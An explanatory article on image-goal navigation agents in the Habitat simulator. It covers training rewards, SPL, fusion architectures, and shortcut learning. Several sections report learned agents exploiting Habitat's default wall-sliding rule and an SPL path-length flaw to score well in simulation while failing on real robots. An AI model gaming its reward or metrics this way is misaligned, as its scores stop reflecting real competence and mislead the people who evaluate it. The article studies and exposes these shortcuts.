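# Shortcut learning in simulated navigation: what image-goal agents learn when the simulator lets them slide along walls

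## The image-goal task and what an agent is meant to learn from it

In image-goal navigation, a robot or simulated agent receives a photograph and has to travel to the spot where it was taken. The agent has no map or coordinates, only the images from its own camera, and it is usually in a building it has never entered before. A household robot, for example, could be given a photo of someone's desk and go to check whether a laptop is there. Most work concerns agents that move across a floor, but *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza, 2026) extended the task to small drones. Its agent succeeded on 82.3% of 1,000 flights through environments it had not trained in.

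Many of these agents learn by trial and error in a simulator. A high score there may mean that an agent has learned to find its way by sight, but the agent may also rely on a quirk of the simulator that no real building shares, such as a default setting that lets it slide along any wall it hits. Telling these cases apart requires some detail about the task, the training and the scores.

### One episode in Habitat

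Much of this research uses the simulator Habitat, which Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) presented as a common platform for training virtual robots. Physical robots learn no faster than real time and can damage themselves or hurt people, and experiments with them are hard for other laboratories to repeat. Habitat loads three-dimensional scans of real buildings, from collections such as Gibson and Matterport3D, and renders the view from a camera inside them at several thousand frames per second. It also keeps a navigation mesh, a map of the floor where the agent's body can stand. The body is an upright cylinder, 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall in the experiments of Savva and colleagues.

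*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025), a large NAVER LABS Europe study comparing agents, uses rules typical of the field. An episode begins with the agent somewhere in a scanned Gibson home. The agent is given a photograph taken at the goal position, elsewhere in the same home. At every step it receives a colour image of 112 × 112 pixels and picks one of four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. The episode is a success if the agent picks the stop action within 1 m of the goal position and within 1,000 steps.

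That budget is generous. In point-goal navigation, a related task where the agent is given the distance and direction to the goal, Savva and colleagues found that shortest paths in Gibson homes averaged about 7 m. A near-perfect agent needed a median of 60 actions and a maximum of 207. If image-goal episodes in the same homes are roughly as long, an agent can search several rooms, double back and collide with furniture many times within the budget.

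The stop action prevents an agent from succeeding just by wandering past the goal. This could happen in some early studies, which ended an episode as soon as the agent came near the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's recommendations on how to measure navigation, argued that the agent must signal that it has arrived. It also suggested a default tolerance of twice the agent's body width, which would be 0.4 m for Habitat's cylindrical agent. The image-goal tolerance is looser, at 1 m. *AnyImageNav* (2026) describes it as good enough for finding objects but too coarse for a robot that must then grasp one.

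The image-goal task has no single official version, as Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) complained in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*. Studies use different cameras, agent bodies and test episodes, which makes published scores hard to compare. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported 94.0% success on Gibson in *Think before Go*, among the highest so far, but that was for an agent that turns 30° at a time and has 500 steps. The goal photographs also usually come from random positions, so some show little more than a bare wall.

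### What the task is supposed to demand

Monaci and colleagues divide the task into two skills. Core navigation covers detecting free space and obstacles, keeping some internal record of the past, and deciding where to move. Directional comparison means comparing the current view with the goal photograph to work out which way the goal lies. An image-goal agent needs this second skill because it has to extract the direction from pixels, whereas a point-goal agent is given the direction in its instruction.

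Comparing the current view with the goal image is mostly a geometric problem. A randomly placed goal camera may show the corner of a corridor, and recognising it as a corridor doesn't help much in a home with three of them. The agent has to find matching parts of the two images and use the differences between them. If a door frame fills half the goal image but looks small in the current view, the goal camera was closer to that door. Fully locating the goal camera means finding its relative pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the current camera. In *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) describe this part of the problem as harder to learn than navigation to a named category of object, such as "a chair".

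The agent also can't use image comparison to find its way until its current view overlaps with the goal photograph. When the goal is in another room, the agent must first explore, and Li and colleagues observed that agents which rely on matching images tend to wander aimlessly in this phase. A successful episode can therefore contain a long stretch of core navigation and only a short final stretch in which the photograph gives any direction, and the success score does not separate the two.

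### Training by reward

The agents in the study by Monaci and colleagues are neural networks with a common layout. A visual encoder turns the current image and the goal photograph into a list of numbers, called features. A recurrent memory combines these features with the previous action and its own earlier state, so something the agent saw twenty steps ago can still affect what it does now. The policy then converts the memory's state into a probability for each of the four actions, and the agent samples its next action from them. The memory, the policy and a small encoder for previous actions make up the action part of the network. Competing designs differ mainly in the visual encoder.

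In reinforcement learning nobody shows the agent a correct route. The simulator returns a number after each action, the reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more of it. Monaci and colleagues used this reward at each step:

r = K · success − Δgeo − λ

Here success is 1 if the agent has just stopped within 1 m of the goal and 0 otherwise, and K is 10. The term Δgeo is the increase in geodesic distance to the goal, the length of the shortest walkable path, so a step that brings the agent 0.25 m closer adds 0.25 to the reward. The constant λ is 0.01, a small penalty for each step. Anderson and colleagues recommend geodesic over straight-line distance because a goal just behind a wall can be one metre away in a straight line but much farther on foot. The simulator computes the geodesic distance during training but never gives it to the agent, which has only its images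 in a test.

Suppose an agent starts 7 m from the goal and stops half a metre short of it after 60 actions. Before discounting, its rewards total 10 + 6.5 − 0.6 = 15.9. Another agent wanders and reaches the same spot after 400 actions. Its distance terms still sum to 6.5, because moving back towards the goal regains any reward lost by moving away. Its total is 10 + 6.5 − 4 = 12.5, nearly four-fifths of the first agent's. The formula has no penalty for hitting things and no term that depends on the photograph.

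In *Zero Experience Required*, Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman (2022) objected that this reward ignores which way the agent is facing. If the goal photograph shows an oven, for example, an agent can collect the full reward by stopping nearby while facing a book on the counter, and it may then learn a meaningless association between oven and book. They added a reward for turning towards the goal view once the agent is within 1 m of the goal, and made half of the final bonus conditional on facing within 25° of that view. Monaci and colleagues kept the simpler reward, under which an agent can learn to compare images only because doing so helps it get closer to the goal and stop in the right place.

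The network is usually trained on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between recording what copies of the agent do in the simulator and making several passes over the recording to adjust the network. For each recorded action it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a learned forecast (the value function). It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To limit how much one batch of experience can change the network, PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band. This is called clipping, and the band that did best in the paper's tests was 0.8 to 1.2. On the paper's seven simulated robot tasks, the average score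 was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where the untrained policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1.

Learning all this usually takes tens or hundreds of millions of interactions, and sometimes billions, according to Al-Halah and colleagues. Monaci and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps in 72 Gibson homes. A physical robot taking one action per second would need almost sixteen years for that, so these agents train in a simulator, and its rules shape nearly everything they learn.

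### Success rate and SPL

Researchers then test the agent in homes that it has not seen, 14 of them in the standard Gibson split, and report two figures. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. SPL, or success weighted by path length, also takes the route into account. Anderson and colleagues defined it over N episodes as

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

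where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path in episode i, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Take four episodes, each with a shortest path of 8 m. The agent succeeds in three of them, with paths of 8, 10 and 16 m, and fails in the fourth. The episodes contribute 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The success rate is 75% and the SPL is 2.3 / 4, or 57.5%.

SPL is a strict measure, and in 2018 Anderson and colleagues expected 50% to count as a good result in unfamiliar and reasonably complex buildings. Li and colleagues now report 71.2% on Gibson. But SPL is based on path length and ignores contact with obstacles, so an agent that scrapes along every wall loses nothing as long as its path is short. Anderson and colleagues suggested reporting such contact as an extra measure. If they had made it part of the main score, the field might have noticed the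 sliding problem in image-goal agents sooner.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named the general problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those in the real world. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

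A shortcut is different from ordinary overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and fails on any new ones. Krantz and colleagues trained an agent for 3.5 billion steps to find particular objects from photographs. It did well in the training homes but succeeded in 5.5% of episodes in new ones, which looks like overfitting. Testing in unseen homes exposes that kind of failure, but not a shortcut that is present in every home. The 14 Gibson test homes have new floor plans and furniture, but the simulator, the cylinder-shaped body and the collision rules are the same as in training, so a shortcut that depends on those rules would still work there.

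Geirhos and colleagues counted the gap between simulated and real robots as a possible case of shortcut learning, with agents adapting to specific details of the simulation. They also concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". In navigation the criterion is fairly firm, because the agents are meant to end up in physical robots. Anderson and colleagues repeat an old quip among roboticists, "Simulations are doomed to succeed", which reflects a long-standing wariness of success in simulation.

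An agent's score can reveal little about the ability behind it, as the point-goal results of Savva and colleagues show. They trained one agent with a colour camera and another with no vision, only a position sensor and compass. On Gibson, the agent with the camera succeeded in 64% of episodes and the blind agent, which apparently followed walls, in 62%. Without the blind agent's result, a reader might have credited the camera for the other agent's success.

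Three claims about image-goal agents are easily confused. The first is that the simulator makes the task easier. If collisions barely hinder it, a competent agent will finish more episodes than it would if they left it stuck, so a lower score under the stricter rule would not be evidence of a shortcut. The second, stronger claim is that the agent has come to depend on the lenient rule, steering into walls because it will slide along them and getting stuck when it can't. The third is that the agent lacks the intended skill and could not infer the goal's direction from two images under any collision rule. Either of the last two claims can be true without the other.

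A drop in score between a lenient and a strict simulator is compatible with all three, so researchers need other experiments to distinguish them. They can train an agent under the lenient rule and test it under the strict one without further training. If the lenient rule only made the task easier, this agent should do about as well as one trained under the strict rule from the start. If the agent depends on the lenient rule, it should do worse, though it might recover with further training. It could also do better, if it learned something from easier practice that it would not have learned under the strict rule. Researchers can test for the missing skill more directly by freezing the visual encoder, training a small network (a probe) on its features, and measuring how accurately the probe recovers the relative pose of the goal camera.

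## How sliding along walls works and why it pays

When an agent walks into a wall at an angle, Habitat's sliding rule moves it along the wall instead of stopping it, so the agent can keep making progress without detecting the wall or steering away from it.

### One blocked step

Habitat only checks each forward step against the navigation mesh, without simulating the agent's weight or friction. AI Habitat's documentation page *esp::nav::PathFinder class* describes the mesh as a collection of flat polygons. They mark where the centre of the agent's cylindrical body can be, so the edge of the mesh runs roughly one body radius away from each wall. In a doorway 0.8 m wide, an agent 0.2 m wide has a strip of mesh about 0.6 m across.

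When the agent chooses to move forward, Habitat computes the point 0.25 m straight ahead. If the agent can walk to that point on the mesh, it goes there. If the point lies outside the mesh, the result depends on the sliding setting, as *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes. With sliding on, Habitat projects the endpoint back onto the mesh, and the agent ends up further along the boundary. With sliding off, Habitat rejects the move, and the agent stays at or near where it was. Turning works the same under both settings because the agent is a cylinder, which takes up the same space whichever way it faces.

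AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration* describes the setting, `allow_sliding`, as "Whether or not the agent can slide on NavMesh collisions." The function `step_filter`, listed in AI Habitat's *habitat sim.simulator.Simulator*, uses this setting to find a valid endpoint for each move. Two lower-level functions handle the geometry. `tryStep` returns the navigable point closest to the requested endpoint that the agent can reach from its starting point. `tryStepNoSliding` does the same but does not allow movement along walls. The point must be reachable because, at a thin partition, the closest piece of mesh to the endpoint may be in the next room, and the agent could otherwise step through the wall.

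A slide changes the agent's position but not its heading. The agent still faces the wall at the same angle, so if it moves forward again, it slides again.

Habitat registers a collision under both settings. Pham and colleagues give the test as

collision = 1 if ‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖², and 0 otherwise

where p is the agent's starting position, p* is the position it asked for and p′ is the position it got. In other words, a collision is any step that the mesh made shorter. The test is sensitive: if an agent is already touching a straight wall, stepping into it at an angle of just 1° is enough. But the image-goal agents that Monaci and colleagues trained do not receive this signal. They have to infer a collision from what they see.

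With sliding off, when a collision stops the agent from moving, its next image is identical to its last one, so it can detect the problem only by remembering that it just tried to move. Trying again doesn't help. Pham and colleagues studied agents that follow written directions in Habitat, and logged what happened when an agent stepped forward from a position and heading where an earlier forward step had stalled. One agent did this 28,428 times and collided every time. The agent also can't move backward, so it has to turn until the way ahead is clear.

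### Why sliding is a common default

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) says that sliding is common in game engines because it makes human control smooth. A player who clips a door frame while holding down the forward key can glide past it instead of having to stop, back up and line up again. Habitat's navigation mesh relies on two path-finding libraries, Recast and Detour, and Epic Games includes Detour in its game engine. In Epic's version of Detour, the function *moveAlongSurface* returns the closest reachable position when a move cannot reach its endpoint, which is much the same rule as Habitat's.

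Other research simulators also allowed sliding. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that it was on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and present in AI2-THOR and the simulator released with the Gibson scans. They point out that sliding matches neither real physics nor the safety precautions on many robots, whose bump sensors force a stop on contact.

Human players have little reason to exploit sliding, because they can see the wall and are usually trying to walk around normally. An agent in training tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward, whether or not they resemble normal walking, and sliding along a wall earns a lot of reward.

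### What a slide earns

In an idealised case, an agent is touching a long, straight wall and heading at 30° to it, and the goal lies further along the wall in the direction the agent is partly facing. As in Monaci and colleagues' work, the reward is the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus 0.01 for every step, plus 10 for stopping in the right place.

When the agent chooses to move forward, the requested 0.25 m step has a component of 0.25 × sin 30° = 0.125 m into the wall and one of 0.25 × cos 30° ≈ 0.217 m along it. With sliding on, Habitat discards the component into the wall and keeps the other. The agent gets 0.217 m closer to the goal and earns 0.217 − 0.01, or about +0.21. A perfectly aligned step would have earned +0.24, so walking into the wall still earns 86% of the best possible reward for a single step.

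With sliding off, the same action earns −0.01. To make progress again, the agent has to turn 10° three times, at a cost of another 0.03, and only then can it walk along the wall. The same arithmetic gives the results for other angles:

| Angle between heading and wall | Progress per forward step, sliding on | Reward per forward step, sliding on | Reward per forward step, sliding off | Turns of 10° needed, sliding off |
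|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.246 m | +0.24 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.217 m | +0.21 | −0.01 | 3 |
| 60° | 0.125 m | +0.12 | −0.01 | 6 |
| 80° | 0.043 m | +0.03 | −0.01 | 8 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 9 |

With sliding on, an agent that walks into a wall earns a positive reward at any angle up to about 88°, as long as it slides towards the goal. Only an almost head-on collision stops it.

Even a well-trained agent has no reason to turn parallel to a short stretch of wall, although each aligned step earns more. Covering 3 m of wall by sliding at 30° takes 14 actions. Turning first takes 15, made up of three turns and 12 forward steps. Both routes earn the same 3 points for the distance, so sliding scores higher by one step's penalty. Turning first takes fewer actions only when the wall runs for nearly 5 m, and most walls in a home reach a door or a corner before that. The reward therefore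 gives an agent almost no incentive to avoid walls, even if it can see them clearly.

With sliding off, an agent that hits the wall once, makes three turns and carries on also loses little, 0.04 against a success bonus of 10. But an agent that kept pressing forward for all 1,000 steps allowed would lose 10 points in step penalties and miss the bonus too. Monaci and colleagues observed that agents that hit a wall with sliding off were often stuck and typically had to turn to get free.

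Recovery is hardest for an agent that has barely begun to learn. Suppose it picks each of its four actions with equal probability while facing the wall at 30°. With sliding on, it moves as soon as it picks forward, so it has about a 1 in 2 chance of moving before it picks stop. With sliding off, it must first make three more turns away from the wall than towards it, then pick forward, all without picking stop. The chance of that is about 1 in 44. Proximal policy optimization can only reinforce actions that the agent has tried. With sliding on, a single action brings an immediate reward, while with sliding off the useful sequence is rare and the reward comes only after several steps.

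This example is simpler than a furnished home. Real obstacles have corners and gaps, and a slide can carry an agent away from the goal or into a dead end, in which case the distance term turns negative and the agent loses reward. Even so, a badly aimed step usually achieves something when sliding is on, whereas it usually achieves nothing when sliding is off.

### The loophole in path length

Kadian and colleagues discovered the problem while investigating why agents' scores in Habitat poorly predicted their performance on a physical robot. Their point-goal navigation agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles. The researchers called such exploits "a sign of success of large-scale reinforcement learning", because the agent is maximising its reward. They compared the behaviour with earlier cases, such as simulated creatures that evolved to be tall and fall over instead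 of learning to walk.

They also found a flaw in how Habitat measured the agents' paths for SPL. Habitat added up the straight-line distances between the agent's successive positions. This is accurate for an ordinary step or a slide along a straight wall, but when the agent slides round a corner in one step, the straight line between its old and new positions passes through the obstacle.

Suppose a slide takes the agent 0.125 m along one side of a right-angled corner and then 0.125 m along the other. The agent has travelled 0.25 m, but Habitat records only the diagonal, √(0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.177 m, as though the agent had walked through the corner. The recorded path is 29% shorter than the real one. Kadian and colleagues call such paths "better than optimal" because the recorded length can be less than that of the shortest walkable route.

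The SPL formula never divides by less than the length of the shortest path, so an agent with an impossibly short recorded path scores 1, no higher than one that walked the shortest route exactly. But sliding can hide detours. If the shortest path is 8 m and the agent actually covers 8.4 m, its SPL should be 8 / 8.4, or 0.95. If the agent slid round six corners like the one above, Habitat would record a path of about 7.96 m and give it a score of 1.

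In this example, six corner-cuts raise SPL by only 0.05 in a single episode, so a large difference in SPL probably has other causes, mainly whether the agent reaches the goal. The loophole does not affect the success rate, which does not depend on path length. It also does not affect training under the reward of Monaci and colleagues, which depends on the remaining distance to the goal and the number of steps. An agent trained on that reward slides because sliding brings it closer to the goal, whether or not Habitat measures its path correctly.

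### How far wall-following can go

If sliding lets an agent follow walls without penalty, these agents may mostly be following walls. The near-equal success of Savva and colleagues' blind agent makes this reasonable to suspect, and Batra and colleagues note that collisions in those experiments led to sliding. Sliding especially helps an agent with no vision, because the agent doesn't need to detect obstacles.

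Kadian and colleagues tested how well pure wall-following could do by programming an idealised version of it, which they call an oracle. The oracle had a top-down map of the building and headed straight for the goal. Whenever it met an obstacle, it followed the wall in whichever direction was shorter. It never collided or got stuck. They compared it with a learned agent that had only a depth camera, which measures the distance to surfaces, and its position relative to the goal. They trained and tested this agent with sliding off.

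On the Gibson validation episodes, the oracle reached an SPL of 0.46 and the learned agent 0.59. In episodes longer than 10 m, the oracle scored only 0.05 and the learned agent 0.23. The oracle did respectably overall because many episodes are short, and the straight line to the goal may then cross only one or two obstacles. In longer episodes, the goal is more likely to be several rooms away, and heading towards it can lead into a room with no exit on the side facing the goal.

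These results are good evidence that wall-following alone does not solve navigation in real floor plans, even when it is executed perfectly and with a map. They are weaker evidence about how often the oracle reached the goal, because SPL also penalises long detours. Wall-following tends to produce such detours, so some of the gap may come from successful runs that took long routes rather than from failures.

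Unlike an image-goal agent, the oracle also always knew where the goal was. An image-goal agent that only followed walls would not know which wall to follow or when to stop. A high success rate therefore requires more than sliding, if only the ability to recognise the goal when it comes into view. Sliding can still make up for poor steering on the way there, so a high score with sliding on is hard to interpret.

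### The 2020 challenge rules

Kadian and colleagues modified Habitat so that users could switch sliding off. The organisers of the Habitat Challenge, an annual competition for navigation agents, had allowed sliding in 2019 but soon adopted the change. For the 2020 track on finding objects, Batra and colleagues disabled sliding, citing the finding that agents used it to cheat and that such agents "fail disastrously in the real world".

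They changed the agent's body and movements at the same time, to match LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot. The cylinder's radius grew from 0.1 m to 0.18 m, which narrows the usable strip in a 0.8 m doorway from 0.6 m to 0.44 m and makes it easier to clip the frame. Each turn grew from 10° to 30°. Kadian and colleagues had made the same change to turning because the robot lost track of its position when it stopped and started too often, and larger turns meant fewer stops. Larger turns also make it easier to recover from a collision. In the example of the wall at 30°, one turn would free the agent, instead of the three needed by image-goal agents that still turn 10° at a time, like those of Monaci and colleagues.

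Later work on point-goal navigation also turned sliding off. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) did so in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* so that their agent could not exploit it, and they also counted an episode as a failure after 40 collisions. In 2025, Monaci and colleagues described a consensus in the field that sliding should be off.

Sliding, however, stayed on by default in Habitat itself. Batra and colleagues published their complete configuration file, hoping to prevent inconsistencies. A team that starts from that file gets an agent that stops at walls, while a team whose own files never mention `allow_sliding` gets one that slides. The difference is easy to miss because Habitat can combine settings from several files, and Monaci and colleagues sometimes found it cumbersome to work out which value an experiment had used.

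## How agents compare the current view with the goal photograph

Sliding became an issue in image-goal navigation because of a surprising result in *FGPrompt* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reported that a small network had learned to reach goal photographs from reward alone. Most competing agents either scored far lower or relied on large networks already trained on images. Monaci and colleagues later found that the code behind the result left sliding on. To judge how much sliding contributed, it helps to know what such a network can compute from two images, which depends largely on where the network combines them.

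### Matching parts of the two images

Suppose the agent's camera and the goal camera both take pictures 112 pixels wide with a 90° field of view, and both face the same wall squarely. In the agent's current view, a door 0.8 m wide takes up 11 pixels, and its centre is 28 pixels to the right of the middle. If the agent has learned how wide doors usually are, it can work out that the door is 4 m ahead and 2 m to the right. In the goal photograph, the same door is in the middle and takes up 22 pixels, so the goal camera was 2 m in front of it. The goal is therefore 2 m ahead of the agent and 2 m to its right, which is 45° to the right, while the door is 27° to the right.

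To compare the current view with the goal photograph, the agent must match an object, such as a door, across the two images and locate it in each. If the cameras face different directions as well as being in different places, one matched object is not enough. Turning a camera shifts near and far objects by about the same angle, while moving it shifts near objects more, so the agent needs matches at several distances to distinguish turning from moving.

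Monaci and colleagues conjecture that successful agents must compute some form of this local correspondence, because a goal photograph may not show an object distinctive enough to identify the place.

### Late fusion

In late fusion, separate networks encode the current view and the goal photograph. The simplest version that Monaci and colleagues tested uses two small convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. Each network reduces its image to 128 numbers. The agent can begin comparing the images only when its memory receives the two lists side by side.

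The drawback of late fusion is that each network summarises its image without access to the other image. In the example above, the summary of the current view would have to include the door's position, its width and enough of its appearance to distinguish it from other doors. But that image alone doesn't show that the door is the part that matters. Late fusion can therefore support local matching only if the summaries preserve a lot of spatial detail.

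With enough pre-training, late fusion can still score well. OVRL-V2, a leading agent when FGPrompt appeared, encodes its two images separately and reached 82.0% success on Gibson. Its encoder is a large vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and combines information across them. The encoder was pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of single images. Monaci and colleagues cite a test in which enlarging OVRL-V2's network from 50.9 to 179.2 million parameters without pre-training lowered success by 2.4 percentage points.

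### Channel stacking and space-to-depth

Channel stacking combines the current view and the goal photograph into one input, which a single network processes from its first layer. Each colour image has three channels, for red, green and blue, so the combined input has six.

The network's filters can now compare the two images directly, though at first only at matching locations. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small window, across all six channels. If its weights are positive for the current view and negative for the goal, it subtracts the goal from the current view, and the result is close to zero wherever the two agree. This makes it easy to detect when the agent has arrived and is facing the right way.

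Working out a direction from further away is harder. The door in the example is 28 pixels further to the right in one image than in the other, so a small filter in the first layer cannot cover both copies. Only deeper layers, where each filter draws on a larger region, can compare them. According to Monaci and colleagues, a deep enough network can find correspondences this way, but not necessarily efficiently, because it has to collect the results of matches in many filters.

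Stacking the two images also works with a vision transformer. Each patch then contains the same square of both images, and the network can learn to compare the current-view half of one patch with the goal half of any other. A single layer can therefore compare distant parts of the two images.

FGPrompt's smaller network uses another method, space-to-depth reshaping, to bring distant pixels together. The reshaping divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and moves the 16 pixels of each block into the channels, so a stacked input of 112 × 112 pixels with 6 channels becomes a 28 × 28 grid with 96 channels. This discards nothing, but a 3 × 3 filter now covers 12 × 12 of the original pixels. The network reshapes its data again before later layers, and after the second reshaping a 3 × 3 filter can cover about half the width of the image, enough to span both copies of the door.

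The step comes from TResNet, an image-classification network that used it to save memory. Monaci and colleagues tested whether it could replace more elaborate matching while using less computation. With sliding on, the step barely changed the success of agents that used channel stacking.

### Mid fusion

Sun and colleagues also built a version of FGPrompt that keeps two encoders but lets the goal photograph change how the network processes the current view. This mid fusion uses FiLM, or feature-wise linear modulation, an existing technique for adjusting one network's features with information from another source. For each feature z of the current view, the network calculates

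ẑ = γ · z + β, with γ = f(g) and β = h(g)

where g stands for the goal photograph's features at the same stage of processing, and f and h are small learned functions. The scale γ strengthens or weakens the feature and the shift β raises or lowers it. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at some point in the current view. If the goal's features there produce a scale of 3 and a shift of 1, its strength becomes 7. If they produce a scale of 0.1 and no shift, it falls to 0.2 and has little effect on later layers.

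The functions f and h preserve the layout of the goal's features, so γ and β can differ from one part of the image to another. After 50 million training steps, agents using mid fusion succeeded in 77.3% of episodes. When Sun and colleagues first averaged each goal feature over the whole photograph, which keeps information about what the photograph contains but discards where it is, success fell to 32.0%. Fusing only in the fourth block of layers, where the features are coarser, gave 52.5%, compared with 77.3% in the first block. Both results suggest that the comparison needs local detail.

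### Cross-attention in DEBiT

Bono and colleagues' agent, DEBiT, uses cross-attention, which can match any part of one image directly with any part of the other. It cuts each 112 × 112 image into 49 patches. One transformer encodes the two images separately, and a second compares them. For each patch of the current view, the second transformer calculates a similarity score with all 49 goal patches, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the goal patches' features. If the patch containing a door gives most of its weight to the goal patch containing the same door, the network has matched the two, even if the door is in a different part of each image.

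The comparison runs through several such layers, eight in the two larger versions of DEBiT. DEBiT then reduces the result for each of the 49 patches to 64 numbers, so the rest of the agent receives 3,136 numbers that preserve the layout of the current view.

When trained with reward alone for 100 million steps, DEBiT's "Base" version, whose comparison encoder has 55 million parameters, succeeded in only 6.8% of episodes. Bono and colleagues argue that reward is too weak a signal for such a complex matching problem, especially as the agent has to learn core navigation at the same time.

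They therefore trained the comparison encoder in two stages before any navigation:

1. **Cross-view completion.** The network receives two overlapping views of a scene, one with many patches hidden, and has to reconstruct the hidden patches. The second view helps only if the network can work out which parts of it correspond to the gaps. Bono and colleagues used 1.8 million image pairs from Habitat. This stage needs no pose labels.
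2. **Relative pose and visibility.** The network receives a current view and a goal photograph, and predicts the goal camera's relative pose and how much of the goal photograph is visible in the current view. The simulator supplied the correct answers for nearly 69 million pairs.

The training loss for one pair in the second stage is

|v − v*| + 1[v* > τ] · (|t − t*| + |R − R*|)

v is the visible share of the goal photograph's patches, t is the position of the goal camera relative to the current one, and R is its relative orientation. Asterisks mark the correct values. The term in square brackets is 1 if the true visibility is above a threshold τ of 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the network for a wrong pose when the images barely overlap, but the network still learns to predict that the overlap is low. This prediction is useful because low visibility suggests that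 the agent should explore instead of heading in a guessed direction.

Both pre-training stages substantially improved success. After 100 million steps of navigation training, the Base version reached 81.2% success with both stages, 65.7% with cross-view completion alone and 23.6% with pose and visibility alone. Pose and visibility training did not help an agent without a suitable architecture. A late-fusion agent with this pre-training succeeded in 8.0% of episodes, no better than a similar agent without it. DEBiT's published configuration disabled sliding, so none of these scores depended on it.

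In the simplest version of DEBiT, all but the final layer of the comparison encoder stays frozen during navigation training, while that layer and the rest of the agent are trained with reward. Freezing speeds up training and avoids the need to train a large encoder with reward, which had failed from scratch. It is also somewhat restrictive, since success rose from 82.0% to 94.0% when Bono and colleagues inserted small trainable layers, called adapters, into the largest version's frozen encoder. They doubt that the adapters improved pose estimation, and suggest that the adapters let more kinds of information reach the policy. An agent that received only the predicted pose and visibility, without the encoder's richer features, reached 20% success in training.

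DEBiT's encoder for comparing images is frozen, so it can't learn to detect a chair in the agent's path. A second, smaller encoder takes only the current view as input and is trained with reward to provide what the agent needs for core navigation. The agent therefore learns to move around a building from reward, but most of its ability to compare images comes from pre-training.

### The claim that reward was enough

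FGPrompt appeared to make such pre-training unnecessary. Sun and colleagues trained it from random weights for 500 million steps on Gibson homes. With channel stacking and a nine-layer convolutional network, it succeeded in 90.4% of episodes in unseen homes, with an SPL of 66.5%. A 50-layer network raised these figures to 92.3% and 68.5%. OVRL-V2 was about fifty times the size of the nine-layer version but reached 82.0% success and 58.7% SPL. FGPrompt had leading results in October 2023, but later agents, including DEBiT with adapters, have exceeded them.

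To find out what produced the improvement, Sun and colleagues trained several versions for 50 million steps each. They differed in how the two images met:

| How the network combines the images | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Separate encoding with shared weights | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| Images along an extra axis, with 3D filters | 20.5% | 17.3% |
| Separate encoders plus coordinates of matched points | 41.6% | 24.7% |
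| Images side by side | 54.8% | 37.2% |
| Mid fusion with FiLM | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Channel stacking | 78.9% | 54.7% |

Channel stacking did six times as well as separate encoders. Assuming all these versions used the same simulator settings, sliding alone cannot explain the difference, because the agent with separate encoders could slide too. But sliding may explain part of FGPrompt's lead over an earlier agent from Al-Halah and colleagues. That agent reached 29.2% success with late fusion, nearly the same nine-layer network and the same reward, but with sliding off.

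Sun and colleagues also tried using existing software to find matching points in the two images and giving the agent their coordinates. This more than tripled success, but channel stacking achieved nearly twice as much success again without any ready-made matches. The matching software cannot help when the images do not overlap, and it sometimes matches the wrong points. Channel stacking may also have succeeded partly through cues that need no precise matching, such as how similar the two views look overall. When Sun and colleagues later altered the goal camera, channel stacking lost more of its success than mid fusion did.

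More flexible matching also didn't help an agent that learned only from reward. When Sun and colleagues replaced FiLM with an attention layer that used goal features to find related features in the current view, essentially cross-attention, success fell from 77.3% to 13.9%. Together with DEBiT's failure to learn from scratch, this suggests that the design best suited to matching is not necessarily the easiest to train by reward.

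If FGPrompt really had learned to find the goal's direction from reward, the result would matter beyond navigation. Relative pose estimation is useful wherever a computer has to work out how two photographs relate in space, and training it usually requires many image pairs with known camera positions. Monaci and colleagues point out that learning it from navigation reward would remove the need for these labels. Training would still use position information, because the reward depends on the agent's distance to the goal, but the network would receive only a number at each step that reflects the agent's progress, never the correct pose.

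### How newer systems make the comparison

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use early comparison, pre-trained features or explicit pose information, often in combination. *PIG-Nav* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) feeds patches of both images into one vision transformer, with a marker showing which image each patch belongs to. Its agent learns from recorded journeys rather than from reward. On two large shooter-game maps absent from its training data, this early fusion raised success from 48.7% to 69.3% and from 28.0% to 54.0%, compared with encoding the images separately. After further training on journeys through those maps, the advantage shrank to four percentage points on one map and about one point on the other. Early fusion therefore seems most useful in places where the agent has not trained.

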